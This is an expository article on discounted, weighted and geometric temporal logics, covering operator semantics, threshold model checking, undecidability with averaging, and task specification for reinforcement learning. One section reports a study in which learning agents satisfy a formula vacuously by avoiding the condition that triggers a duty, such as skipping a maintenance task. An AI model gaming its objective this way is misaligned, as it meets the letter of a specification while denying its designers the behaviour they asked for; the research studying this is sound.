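# Discounted and quantitative temporal logics: grading how well a task formula is satisfied

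## What does yes-or-no satisfaction leave undecided?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time, such as "the tank never overflows" or "every request eventually gets a grant". In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs, and engineers use it to specify what hardware or software must do, then check that it does so. More recently, researchers have used it to specify tasks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A behaviour either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. Several newer logics instead assign each behaviour a number between 0 and 1, so that one behaviour can satisfy a formula better than another.

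### Traces, operators and the usual objective

An atomic proposition is a fact that is either true or false at a given moment, such as *request* or *grant*. A trace is the sequence of sets of atomic propositions that hold at each step of a behaviour. Positions count from 0, so in the trace {request}, {}, {grant}, … a request holds at position 0, nothing at position 1 and a grant at position 2. Standard LTL applies to infinite traces, and a close variant covers finite ones. Besides the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) it has four main temporal operators:

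- **X p** ("next") holds at a position if p holds at the following one. X grant: a grant comes one step from now.
- **p U q** ("until") holds if q holds now or at some later position, and p holds at every position before that. ¬blue U yellow: a robot stays off the blue region until it reaches the yellow one.
- **F p** ("eventually") holds if p holds now or at some later position. F blue: the robot reaches the blue region sooner or later.
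- **G p** ("always") holds if p holds now and at every later position. G ¬blue: the robot never enters the blue region.

The last two operators are abbreviations, with F p standing for true U p and G p for ¬F ¬p. Much of the language's power comes from nesting operators. For example, F G green means that the robot eventually reaches the green region and stays there forever, while G F green means that it visits the region infinitely often.

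To give an agent such a task one needs a model of its surroundings. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A labelling function lists the atomic propositions that are true in each state. A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's actions from the history so far. Running a policy π in an MDP produces a random sequence of states and so, through the labels, a random trace. The standard objective for a formula φ is the satisfaction probability,

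Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[ 1 if the trace satisfies φ, otherwise 0 ].

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) defines an LTL objective this way. The definition is still in use. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues adopt it in *PlatoLTL* (2026) as the goal for simulated robot arms and groups of drones.

A yes-or-no objective does have an advantage, which *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a packet that must travel safely between two computers. On the first route, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. If a received packet costs R and a stolen one costs S, the average cost is R on the first route and pS + (1 − p)R on the second. A designer who minimises average cost can therefore make the second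 route win only by setting R above S, which penalises delivery more than theft. Maximising the probability of satisfying the formula G safe favours the second route without any choice of costs, because the first route satisfies the formula with probability 0 and the second with probability 1 − p.

### Four traces with one verdict

The running example is the formula G(request → F grant), which is satisfied when every request is met by a grant at the same position or later. In this example, the user who makes the request needs the grant to last two steps. The table lists every event in four traces.

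| Trace | Events | Boolean LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | request at 0, grant at 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Late | request at 0, grant at 50 and 51 | 1 |
| Minimal | request at 0, grant at 0 only, no denial | 1 |
| Empty | no request at any position | 1 |

In the first three traces the only request is at position 0, so the formula requires only that a grant occur there or later. A grant at position 0 satisfies this, and so does one at position 50, because F sets no limit on the delay. The grant's duration also makes no difference. In the empty trace the left side of the implication is false at every position, so the implication is true at every position.

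Four policies that each produce one of these traces with certainty all have satisfaction probability 1, as does any policy that picks among them at random. This is a case of indifference, where two traces or policies get the same score and optimisation gives no reason to choose between them. Once there is some risk of failure, a policy that gives worse service can score higher. If granting promptly fails once in a hundred attempts and granting after 50 steps never fails, the prompt policy scores 0.99 and the late one 1.

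Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, describe the same problem with the formula F a. One way to train for satisfaction probability is to translate the formula into an automaton, reward each visit to an accepting state, and discount only at those visits. Every policy that eventually reaches a then earns the same return, however many steps it takes. Jackermeier and Abate prefer to discount every step because in practice they want the agent to be quick, and they accept that the best policy may then satisfy the formula slightly less often.

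Voloshin and colleagues keep the probability and add a second criterion: among the policies that reach the maximum satisfaction probability, they look for the one with the lowest cost. The second criterion is needed because policies can tie on probability, and one of their examples shows how much tied policies can differ. The agent has to visit a certain state infinitely often. One loop has an average cost of 4 per step but misses that state, while a higher-cost loop passes through it. Mixing the two evenly gives an average cost of 5. A policy that takes the higher-cost loop only rarely, but keeps returning to it, still satisfies the task with probability 1, and its average cost can be made arbitrarily close to 4. Among these tied policies, the cost criterion therefore favors those that visit the required state less often.

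### Satisfaction without the event

The empty trace has a longer history than the others, since engineers who verify chips ran into it decades ago. A trace satisfies a formula vacuously when the events the formula was written to govern never occur. Here, every request is answered because none is made. Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, quote a report from IBM's Haifa laboratory that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. According to the report, such a pass always pointed to a real fault in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

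A model checker can test for vacuous satisfaction by replacing the suspect part of the formula with "false" and checking the system again. For example, replacing F grant in G(request → F grant) gives G ¬request. If the system still passes, it never makes a request, so it satisfies the original formula whether or not it issues grants. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999) also shows non-vacuous satisfaction with an "interesting witness", which for this formula is a computation that satisfies it and contains a request.

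A verification engineer checks a system that already exists, so a vacuous pass is a reason to investigate. In reinforcement learning the policy is still being learned, and an agent can learn to avoid the trigger. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) studies this on FrozenLake, a small grid that an agent must cross without falling into a hole. The formula is F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset), so an agent that steps on the square *act* must visit *reset* later. Two routes of eight moves reach the goal, one through *act* and then *reset*, the other avoiding *act*. Both satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn the same task reward.

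The route an agent learned depended on which reward Bacchiani used. With a single reward at the end for satisfying the formula, 44 of 50 training runs ended in a policy more vacuous than the average of comparable policies. Vacuity here is the share of successful traces on which the reset clause made no difference, and the mean excess over that average was 0.237. With an additional reward for progress towards acceptance, the mean excess was −0.165. Bacchiani proves that the two rewards have exactly the same optimal policies, so the difference came from the learning process, for reasons unrelated to what the formula's author wanted. The evidence comes from one small grid and agents that store their values in a table, and larger systems may behave differently. In a second task, a taxi simulation with a maintenance duty, every learned policy under every reward avoided the condition that triggers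 the duty.

The same paper proves that if one formula entails another, and some policy satisfies the stronger one with probability 1, then that policy is also optimal for the weaker one. G ¬request entails G(request → F grant), so if an agent can make sure that no request ever arrives, doing so is an optimal policy for the second formula.

Some ties are harmless, though. In one of Bacchiani's office tasks, the agent may fetch the coffee or the mail first, and of 300 equally successful policies, roughly half chose each order. The specifier may even hope that a formula is satisfied vacuously. Another test formula contains the clause G(enemy_near → F enemy_far), and an agent that never lets the enemy come near has presumably done better than one that keeps escaping. The request formula has the same shape as this one, so the syntax doesn't distinguish good avoidance from bad.

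### How long one waits, and what one gets

*Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2016) starts from an example similar to the running one, except that either a grant or a denial may answer the request. It distinguishes two kinds of quality that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. Temporal quality is higher when a response comes soon after the request than when it comes after a long delay. Propositional quality depends on how a trace satisfies the formula when there are several ways to do so, which lets a specifier rank a grant above a denial. In the table, the late trace has lower temporal quality than the prompt one, and the minimal trace has lower propositional quality than the prompt one. The empty trace fits this distinction less well because it contains no wait to measure and no response to rank, although the paper lists "cases in which no request is issued" among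 those that deserve a different value.

The obvious way to capture temporal quality in ordinary LTL is to set a deadline. "A grant within 10 steps" can be written as grant ∨ X grant ∨ X X grant, continuing up to ten nested X's. The late trace now fails, but a grant at step 0 still ties with a grant at step 10, and a grant at step 11 ties with no grant at all. Once an agent has missed the deadline, nothing it does can change its score, so it has no reason to serve the user late. The deadline also produces some odd rankings. A policy that grants at step 10 half the time and otherwise never grants scores 0.5, while one that reliably grants at step 11 scores 0.

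Adding deadlines divides the possible waiting times into more zones, but there are always finitely many, and the last extends to infinity. Almagor and colleagues made this argument earlier in *Discounting in LTL* (2014), which introduced discounted LTL. LTL satisfaction has only two classes, which are too few to capture the difference between near and far, so they argued that a logic of waiting needs an unbounded range of values. They raised the same objection to "prompt" eventualities, which require some bound on the wait without fixing it in advance. This limitation doesn't matter for a hard deadline, such as a brake that must engage within a tenth of a second, and a specifier who has one should write it down.

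### Where discounting came from

Economists, game theorists and researchers working on Markov decision processes had long given less value to payoffs that arrive later. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar brought this idea to verification in 2003 with *Discounting the future in systems theory*. A unit payoff is worth 1 today, λ tomorrow and λ² the day after, for some discount factor λ between 0 and 1. They argued on engineering grounds that a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today.

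De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2003) built a discounted version of CTL in *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties*. CTL is a temporal logic that describes branching possible futures, whereas LTL describes a single trace. Their two aims were to define how well a system satisfies a specification and to achieve robustness. They call two-valued temporal logic "fragile" because an arbitrarily small change in a model's probabilities can reverse the verdict.

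Suppose a machine starts in working order and breaks down at each later step with probability ε. If ε is 0, the machine satisfies G working with probability 1. If ε is one in ten thousand, the machine eventually breaks down, so the probability is 0. No measurement can rule out a very small positive failure rate. The discounted "always" of de Alfaro and colleagues gives a run whose first breakdown comes at step k the value 1 − λᵏ, where λ is the discount factor, so later breakdowns lower the value less. With λ = 0.99, the expected value is 1 when ε is 0 and about 0.99 when ε is one in ten thousand. They prove in general that the value changes continuously with the system's probabilities when the discount factor is below 1.

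That kind of robustness concerns errors in the model and does not by itself put the four traces in the right order. The later logics address the order more directly. Discounted LTL lowers a formula's value with each step of delay. Geometric LTL gives its temporal operators random deadlines; *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) calls ordinary LTL "too unforgiving" for learning and presents Geometric LTL as a remedy. LTL with quality operators lets the specifier weight different ways of satisfying a formula, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses a finite-trace version to generate rewards for learning agents. With a suitable formula, each of these logics can give the prompt, late, minimal and empty traces different values. Does the graded score then break the ties as the specifier intended?

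## How does discounted LTL score a trace?

Almagor and colleagues' discounted LTL keeps every LTL operator and adds a discounted "until", written U_η, where η is a discounting function. This function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each delay of 0, 1, 2, … steps, and it must strictly decrease and tend to 0 as the delay grows. Exponential discounting, η(k) = λᵏ, and reciprocal discounting, η(k) = 1/(k + 1), both meet these conditions. With λ = 0.9, a delay of 3 steps leaves 0.729 of the value under exponential discounting but only 0.25 under reciprocal discounting. After 50 steps, exponential discounting leaves less, about 0.005 compared with 0.020.

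### The value of each operator

Let V(φ, i) stand for the satisfaction value of φ at position i of a trace. The value of the whole trace is V(φ, 0). These rules determine it, starting from the atomic propositions and working outwards:

| Formula | Value at position i |
|---|---|
| true | 1 |
| p | 1 if p holds at i, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 − V(φ, i) |
| φ ∨ ψ | max{V(φ, i), V(ψ, i)} |
| X φ | V(φ, i + 1) |
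| φ U ψ | sup over k ≥ 0 of min{V(ψ, i + k), V(φ, i + j) for all j < k} |
| φ U_η ψ | sup over k ≥ 0 of min{η(k)·V(ψ, i + k), η(j)·V(φ, i + j) for all j < k} |

"Sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that no candidate exceeds, which equals the maximum when one exists. The rules for "or" and "not" together make "and" a minimum.

In the last row, each k is a step at which ψ might hold. Its score is the value of ψ at that step multiplied by η(k), capped by the lowest discounted value of φ at any earlier step. The formula's value is the highest of these scores. Suppose λ = 0.9 and q first holds at step 3. If p holds at steps 0, 1 and 2, then p U_η q scores 0.729. If p fails at step 1, the score is 0. The discount on φ affects the result only when φ has a graded value. If φ is worth 0.5 at step 2 and 1 at steps 0 and 1, the cap at step 2 is 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, which becomes the value of the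 whole formula.

As in ordinary LTL, the discounted "eventually", F_η φ, is short for true U_η φ, and the discounted "always", G_η φ, is short for ¬F_η ¬φ. If p first holds at step 3, F_0.9 p scores 0.9³ = 0.729. If p first fails at step 3, F_0.9 ¬p scores 0.729, so G_0.9 p scores 1 − 0.729 = 0.271. An agent that maximises F_0.9 p therefore tries to reach p early, and one that maximises G_0.9 p tries to delay the first failure of p.

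Because "or" takes a maximum, once p has held at step 3, later occurrences of p don't raise the score of F_0.9 p. Some laws of Boolean logic also fail. "F_0.9 p or not F_0.9 p" would always be true in Boolean logic, but on this trace it scores max{0.729, 0.271} = 0.729.

### Discounted and ordinary operators in one formula

If a formula contains no discounted operator, its values are always 0 or 1, as in Boolean LTL. A specifier can choose the operators for which delay should count. In the running example, the natural choice is G(request → F_0.9 grant), with an ordinary "always" outside and a discounted "eventually" inside. The implication has the value of F_0.9 grant at positions with a request and 1 at all others. The ordinary G takes the lowest value over all positions. The prompt trace scores 1, and the late trace, with its grant at step 50, scores about 0.005.

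Discounting the outer operator too would change the meaning. Suppose a trace's only request comes at position 50 and is never granted. Under the ordinary G, the trace scores 0, because a neglected request counts fully whenever it arrives. Under G_0.9, it scores 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. Ordinary "eventually" is also useful, for events that only have to happen at some point. Because η tends to 0, a discounted operator would give these events less than full value if they came late enough.

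Almagor and colleagues illustrate the mix of ordinary and discounted operators with a disk whose bits occasionally flip. A repair procedure corrects the errors, but it adds more at first and only helps if it runs for some time. Their formula is G F_η(init ∧ ¬F_μ terminate), where η and μ are discounting functions. Its value rises when the procedure starts more often and when each run lasts longer. Suppose both functions are exponential with λ = 0.9, and the procedure starts every ten steps and runs for five. The worst position is just after a start, nine steps before the next, where the formula's value is 0.9⁹ × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.16. Extending each run to nine steps raises the value to about 0.24. The ordinary G takes the value at the worst position, which suits this example because even one run that stops too early leaves many errors.

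### When every operator is discounted

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) removes this freedom by giving every temporal operator, including "next", an exponential discount factor below 1. X_λ p is worth λ if p holds at the following position, whereas in the 2014 logic X p would be worth 1. The formula p ∨ X_λ q thus scores 1 if p holds now, λ if only q holds one step later, and 0 otherwise. A specifier can no longer require something to hold forever with equal weight at every step. In return, the first steps of a trace almost determine its value, which Alur and colleagues need for learning.

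Different operators may have different factors. In F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p, the first factor rewards an early start and the second rewards a long stay. Consider a block of m consecutive p's that starts at position n. Its value is

λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ),

and the value of the trace is that of its best block. Take λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.8, and compare two traces. In one, p holds at positions 0 and 1 only, which gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. In the other, p holds at positions 2 to 6 only, which gives 0.81 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.54. The longer block wins despite its later start. It would still win, narrowly, if it started at position 5 (about 0.40), and it would lose if it started at position 6 (about 0.357). Boolean LTL scores both traces 0 for F G p, because p doesn't hold forever from any point on.

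The score of G_λ₁ F_λ₂ p depends on gaps without p instead of blocks of p. A five-step gap starting at position 2 subtracts the 0.54 just computed from 1, so a trace with no worse gap scores about 0.46. If the same gap comes at the start of the trace, the score falls to about 0.33.

### Adding up instead of picking a witness

Mandrali (2012) proposed a version of LTL in which some operators add up discounted values, two years before the logic of Almagor and colleagues. The values are weights instead of degrees of truth. A weight is either a non-negative number or −∞, where −∞ stands for "false" and 0 for plain "true". *On weighted first-order logics with discounting* (Mandrali and Rahonis, 2014) gives the full rules. "Or" takes the larger weight, while "and" adds the two. "Always" adds the weights at all positions, each discounted by its distance. "Eventually" still picks the best single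 position. "Until" adds up the weights on the way to each possible end point and then picks the best end point. Each letter of the trace has its own discount factor, so the discount can also depend on what happens along the way.

Suppose each step has a weight of 1 if p holds and 0 if it doesn't, with a discount factor of 0.9. If p holds at steps 0, 1 and 2 and never again, Mandrali's "always" gives the trace a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If p fails only at step 3, the value is 10 − 0.729 = 9.271. Under the 2014 semantics, G_0.9 p has a value of 0.271 on both traces, because it depends only on when p first fails. An agent that has already let p fail once therefore has a reason to make p hold again under Mandrali's "always", but not under G_0.9 p.

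Under Mandrali and Rahonis's rules, a formula without numerical weights keeps its yes-or-no meaning, because multiplying 0 or −∞ by a discount leaves it unchanged. F p, for example, is either true or false. Once weights are present, "eventually" cannot select a late weight without shrinking it. Almagor and colleagues object that a logic which discounts every "eventually" cannot express the traditional, undiscounted one, but under these rules the objection seems to apply only to formulas with weights.

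Mandrali also translated a fragment of the logic into weighted Büchi automata, finite-state machines that read infinite traces and carry a number on each transition. *A translation of weighted LTL formulas to weighted Büchi automata* (Mandrali, 2020) later extended the method to more general ways of combining weights. Many questions about weighted automata are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every instance, but Almagor and colleagues found a way to check their logic with automata that have no weights.

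### Checking a system against a threshold

The systems are Kripke structures, which are finite graphs whose states carry atomic propositions and whose arrows show the possible next states, without probabilities. A path through the graph produces a trace. The value of the system is the infimum of the formula's value over all paths, so the worst behaviour determines the score. Threshold model checking means checking whether this value is at least some number v.

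Suppose a system must score at least 0.7 on G(request → F_0.9 grant). The algorithm searches for a counterexample, a path that scores below 0.7. It builds an automaton whose states are assertions such as "this subformula is above t" or "this subformula is below t", and whose transitions follow the semantics. The whole formula is below 0.7 only if F_0.9 grant is below 0.7 at some position with a request. The automaton nondeterministically chooses that position and then tracks the assertion about F_0.9 grant.

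At each further step, a grant refutes the assertion. If there is no grant, the automaton divides the threshold by 0.9, because each step of delay multiplies the value of a later grant by 0.9. The thresholds are 0.7, 0.778, 0.864, 0.960 and 1.067. No formula has a value above 1, so the last assertion is true whatever follows, and the automaton can stop tracking grants. It has found a request with no grant at the request's position or the next three. A threshold of 0.7 thus amounts to a deadline of three steps. It divides delays into only two groups, although the logic as a whole distinguishes infinitely many.

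For "always", the same calculation is applied to ¬p. G_0.9 p exceeds 0.7 exactly when F_0.9 ¬p stays below 0.3, which requires p to hold at positions 0 to 11. A first failure at position 12 lowers the score by only 0.9¹², or about 0.28. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, call the point beyond which nothing can change whether the score exceeds the threshold an "event horizon".

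Because the discounting functions tend to 0, each positive threshold leads to only finitely many further assertions about the same discounted operator. If they did not tend to 0, the automaton could need infinitely many states. Other thresholds can arise, for example when a negation turns t into 1 − t, but only when the automaton moves to a smaller subformula, and a formula has finitely many of those. A threshold of 0 never reaches the horizon, because dividing 0 by 0.9 gives 0. Almagor and colleagues therefore replace the assertion with an ordinary LTL formula. For example, F_η p is above 0 exactly when F p is true.

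G F_0.9 p can score 0 on a trace where G F p is true. Suppose p holds at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. F_0.9 p is positive at every position, but the gaps between the positions where p holds keep growing, so the infimum of these values, which is the score of G F_0.9 p, is 0. This can't happen on a lasso, a trace that runs through a finite beginning and then repeats a finite loop forever, because there is a longest gap. Lassos are enough for model checking because if an automaton of this kind accepts any trace, it accepts a lasso.

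The automaton built so far is alternating, which means it may have to follow several assertions at once. The next step turns it into an ordinary Büchi automaton, which follows a single state at a time and accepts a trace if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Each state of the new automaton represents a set of assertions. If the alternating automaton has Q states, there are 2^Q such sets, but many are redundant. For example, if F_0.9 grant has to stay below both 0.7 and 0.9, the new automaton only needs to track the 0.7 bound. Dropping the weaker assertions reduces the number of states to about Q raised to a power proportional to the length of the formula.

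Finally, the algorithm combines the Büchi automaton with the Kripke structure and looks for a reachable accepting loop. If it finds one, an engineer can inspect the resulting path, which scores below the threshold. If it finds none, the system passes.

With exponential discounting and rational factors, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. It can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula and the threshold, and no problem solvable in polynomial memory is harder. The memory needed grows logarithmically with the number of states in the system. Slower discounting moves the horizon further away and adds states to the automaton built from the formula. At a threshold of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps away for λ = 0.9 and 459 for λ = 0.99.

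A threshold test doesn't directly give a system's exact value. Almagor and colleagues call a solution to that problem "elusive" because there are infinitely many possible values to test. But repeated tests can approximate the value as closely as one likes. The first test checks whether the value is at least 0.5, the second uses 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on. Seven tests narrow the value to an interval shorter than 0.01.

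### Building a system that meets the threshold

In synthesis, an algorithm has to construct a finite-state machine from the formula. The specifier divides the atomic propositions into inputs, such as requests, and outputs, such as grants, and the machine chooses the outputs. The formula's value must reach the threshold v whatever the inputs are. Almagor and colleagues prove that if some machine keeps the value strictly above v on every trace, their procedure finds a machine that keeps it at v or higher.

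The result is partial because the procedure can miss a machine that guarantees a value of at least v but doesn't always exceed v. The strict and non-strict inequalities differ here for the same reason that lassos were necessary. An automaton built for "above v" accepts every trace with a value above v, but it may also accept one whose value is exactly v, like the trace with growing gaps for v = 0. In model checking one can ignore such a trace and use a lasso instead, but a synthesised machine has to handle every sequence of inputs, including those that never settle into a loop.

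### What averaging breaks

Specifiers often want to balance two goals, but the maximum and minimum can't do this because each returns the value of only one subformula. With the average operator ⊕, the value of φ ⊕ ψ is the mean of the values of φ and ψ. LTL remains decidable with either averaging or discounting alone, but Almagor and colleagues prove that combining them makes it undecidable, even with a single discounting function.

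The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. Such a machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, test whether a counter is 0, jump to another line, and halt. No algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it halts. The proof shows that an algorithm for discounted LTL with averaging could be used to decide this, so that algorithm cannot exist.

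A trace can record a run of the machine. For each step it lists the number of the current instruction, then one x for every unit in the first counter, one y for every unit in the second, and a separator. An ordinary LTL formula can check that the instructions come in a legal order, but not that the counter values are right, since that requires comparing two numbers of unlimited size.

Discounting supplies a way to count. On a block of i consecutive x's, the formula x U_η ¬x has the value η(i), because the first position without an x is i steps away. Since η strictly decreases, different counts always give different values. Averaging supplies the comparison. Let A have the value η(i) and B the value η(j), and consider

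(A ⊕ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ⊕ B).

The first half of the formula has the value (1 + η(i) − η(j))/2, and the second half has the value (1 − η(i) + η(j))/2. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the formula's value is ½ − |η(i) − η(j)|/2. This equals ½ if i = j and is lower otherwise. With λ = 0.9, counts of 3 and 3 give 0.5, while counts of 3 and 4 give about 0.464. With small changes, the formula can test whether a counter has gone up or down by 1.

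Almagor and colleagues combine these tests into one formula that reaches ½ on some trace exactly when the machine halts with both counters at 0. The validity problem is to decide whether a formula's value exceeds a given threshold on every trace. An algorithm for this problem could decide whether the machine halts, given the negation of their formula and the threshold ½. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so validity is undecidable, and they extend the result to model checking.

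The event horizon no longer helps. If a machine's counters are 100 and 101 when they should be equal, the comparison yields about 0.4999987, and larger counters bring the value of an error even closer to ½. Because the threshold is exactly ½, there is no distance beyond which an algorithm can ignore the rest of the trace.

Two milder additions keep the problem decidable. One is multiplying a subformula by a constant, which amounts to one step of discounting. In G(request → (response ∨ ⅔·X response)), for example, a response that comes one step late counts for at most two thirds. The other is letting discounting tend to a value other than 0. Almagor and colleagues describe a scheduler that may run a disk defragmenter when it has time, so that running the tool is a bonus and skipping it isn't a failure. If the value tends to ½ and λ = 0.9, a trace on which the tool never runs scores ½, and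 one on which it first runs at step 3 scores 0.729 + 0.271 × ½ ≈ 0.86.

### Paths that are good enough

The threshold problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every threshold question exactly, but scheduling may not require an exact answer. Nakagawa and Hasuo allow a margin of error ε and look for a path through a Kripke structure whose value is at most ε below the supremum over all paths, rather than testing the structure's worst path.

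A margin is needed even without averaging, because there may be no best path. In the paper's example, p can hold at most once, at a time the scheduler chooses, and the formula is G_η F p. If p holds at step n, then F p is true up to step n and false from step n + 1 onwards, so the path scores 1 − η(n + 1). With λ = 0.9, waiting until step 3 gives about 0.34 and waiting until step 50 gives more than 0.995. Postponing p further always raises the score, but if p never holds, the path scores 0. The supremum is 1, and no path attains it. Any path on which p holds at step 43 or later scores within 0.01 of the supremum.

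For formulas without averaging, repeated threshold tests find such a path. These tests are unavailable for formulas with averaging, so Nakagawa and Hasuo construct an automaton whose states have acceptance values between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. The automaton tracks the accumulated discounts. Once the remaining events can change the result by at most ε, it stops tracking them and uses the lowest value the whole formula could still take. For an average, they build an automaton for each subformula and combine the values. The final automaton never overestimates a trace's value and underestimates it by at most ε.

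The algorithm then combines this automaton with the system. It picks a state with the highest acceptance value among those that are reachable and lie on a loop, and returns a path that leads to that state and then repeats the loop forever. The method works for any operator that is continuous and never decreases when one of its inputs increases, such as a weighted average.

This is consistent with the undecidability proof, which depends on telling ½ from numbers just below it, such as 0.4999987. Finding a path within 0.01 of the optimum doesn't settle which of the two the optimum is, and a smaller margin has the same problem with larger counters.

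The margin makes the problem solvable but not cheap. With exponential discounting and averages, the memory bound is exponential in the size of the formula and the description of ε, compared with polynomial if there are no averages. Nakagawa and Hasuo's experiments show the effect of averaging on the size of the final automaton:

| Formula | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_0.5 p | 10 states | 14 | 16 |
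| F_0.99 p | 462 | 782 | 920 |
| F_0.5 p ⊕ F_0.5 q | 128 | 1,859 | 7,421 |
| F_0.6 p ⊕ F_0.6 q | 477 | 29,655 | no result in 2 minutes |

Without averaging, even a factor of 0.99 is manageable. With averaging, the program failed at the smallest margin when the factor rose from 0.5 to 0.6. Both factors discount steeply. At 0.5, an event seven steps away has lost more than 99% of its value. On random systems with 200 states and up to ten arrows per state, the formula G_0.5 p ⊕ G_0.5 q took about a quarter of a second at a margin of 0.1 and 18 seconds at 0.02. These times are for a prototype on a laptop, but the growth in the number of states comes from the construction itself. The figures give little reason to expect that averaging will be practical with a factor near 1.

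In all of these problems, the scheduler or the worst case determines the path, without randomness. In an MDP, the natural score for a policy is its expected satisfaction value. According to Alur and colleagues, computing an optimal policy for this score is an open problem when the operators have different discount factors, even if all the transition probabilities are known.

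## How does geometric LTL turn discounting into random deadlines?

Geometric LTL treats the discount factor as a chance of survival. At each step, an operator such as F expires with a fixed probability μ. F p is satisfied only if p holds before F expires, and its satisfaction value is the probability that this happens. For example, if a user waiting for a grant has a 10% chance of giving up at each step (μ = 0.1), the value is the probability that the user is still waiting when the grant comes.

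Reinforcement learning researchers have long interpreted discounting this way. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) cites Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook for the identity that a sum of rewards discounted by γ equals the expected total reward of a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses such a random horizon, which reaches step t with probability γᵗ. Geometric LTL gives each temporal operator its own random horizon.

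### One task description for many environments

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues wanted a task description that a designer could write once and use in any environment. They use a small example to argue that reward functions don't allow this.

An agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state, and it can take one of two routes. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. On the second, the agent has probability 1 − p of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, and probability p of entering a bad state that it can never leave. The first route always fails the task, so the second is better whenever p is below 1.

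Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. One step in a bad state costs r, while being stuck there forever costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r. The second route also forfeits the goal reward with probability p, and that reward is worth 0.8 when the agent first enters a bad state. The second route therefore wins only if

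r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

With a slip probability of 0.1, any penalty r above 0.16 works. At 0.15, r has to exceed 0.48. From 0.2 upwards no penalty works, because a larger r penalizes the second route at least as much as the first. Littman and colleagues discuss the case of 0.3, where r would have to be below −0.48, which they compare to "rewarding the agent for bumping into things".

The geometric LTL formula ¬bad U_μ goal gives the first route a score of 0 and the second a score of (1 − p)(1 − μ)², since the goal is two steps away. The second route wins for every slip probability below 1. (The paper calls the second route a₂ and at this point names a₁ as the best action, but its argument supports a₂.)

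The formula solves this problem by adding a memory of whether the agent has already entered a bad state, so a second step there brings no further penalty. The random deadline isn't responsible, since ordinary LTL also ranks the second route higher. The deadline makes learning possible by removing ordinary LTL's sensitivity to tiny changes in the transition probabilities.

Expiry also makes the task description depend partly on the environment, because μ is a probability per step. If an engineer doubles the rate at which a robot chooses actions, every task takes twice as many steps. To keep the same scores, the engineer has to lower a μ of 0.1 to about 0.051. A value of μ that suits a goal ten steps away also gives a very low score to a goal a hundred steps away.

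### A small machine for each formula

To score a formula, Littman and colleagues build a "specification MDP". This is a small machine that reads the trace one position at a time and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state. For the formula p, it reads one position, then accepts if p holds and rejects if it doesn't. For F_μ p and G_μ p it works as follows:

| At the current position | F_μ p | G_μ p |
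|---|---|---|
| p holds | accept | accept with probability μ, otherwise go on to the next position |
| p does not hold | reject with probability μ, otherwise go on to the next position | reject |

The agent fails when F expires, because it has run out of time, but succeeds when G expires, because it has kept p true for as long as it had to.

Suppose p first holds at step n. F_μ p is satisfied only if the operator does not expire at any of the positions 0 to n − 1, so its score is (1 − μ)ⁿ. If instead p first fails at step n, G_μ p is rejected only if the operator does not expire at any of those same positions, so its score is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ. With λ = 1 − μ, these are the values λⁿ and 1 − λⁿ of discounted LTL.

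A geometric deadline is memoryless, meaning its chance of expiring at the next step is still μ however long F has been waiting, so the machine doesn't need to count steps. A fixed deadline of 100 steps would require a counter with about 100 values, but a random deadline that averages 100 steps needs only one waiting state.

### Combining the machine with the environment

The next step is to take the product of the specification MDP and the environment, in which each state pairs an environment state with a specification MDP state. Reaching an accepting state gives a reward of 1, and the run ends at any accepting or rejecting state. The agent can therefore collect the reward at most once, so its expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. Standard planning methods can then find a policy that maximizes this probability.

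The machine that breaks down with probability ε per step shows how the calculation works. Let V be the score of G_μ working while the machine still works. With probability μ, the operator expires and the run succeeds. Otherwise the run continues, and with probability 1 − ε the machine still works at the next position. This gives

V = μ + (1 − μ)(1 − ε)V, so V = μ/(μ + ε − με).

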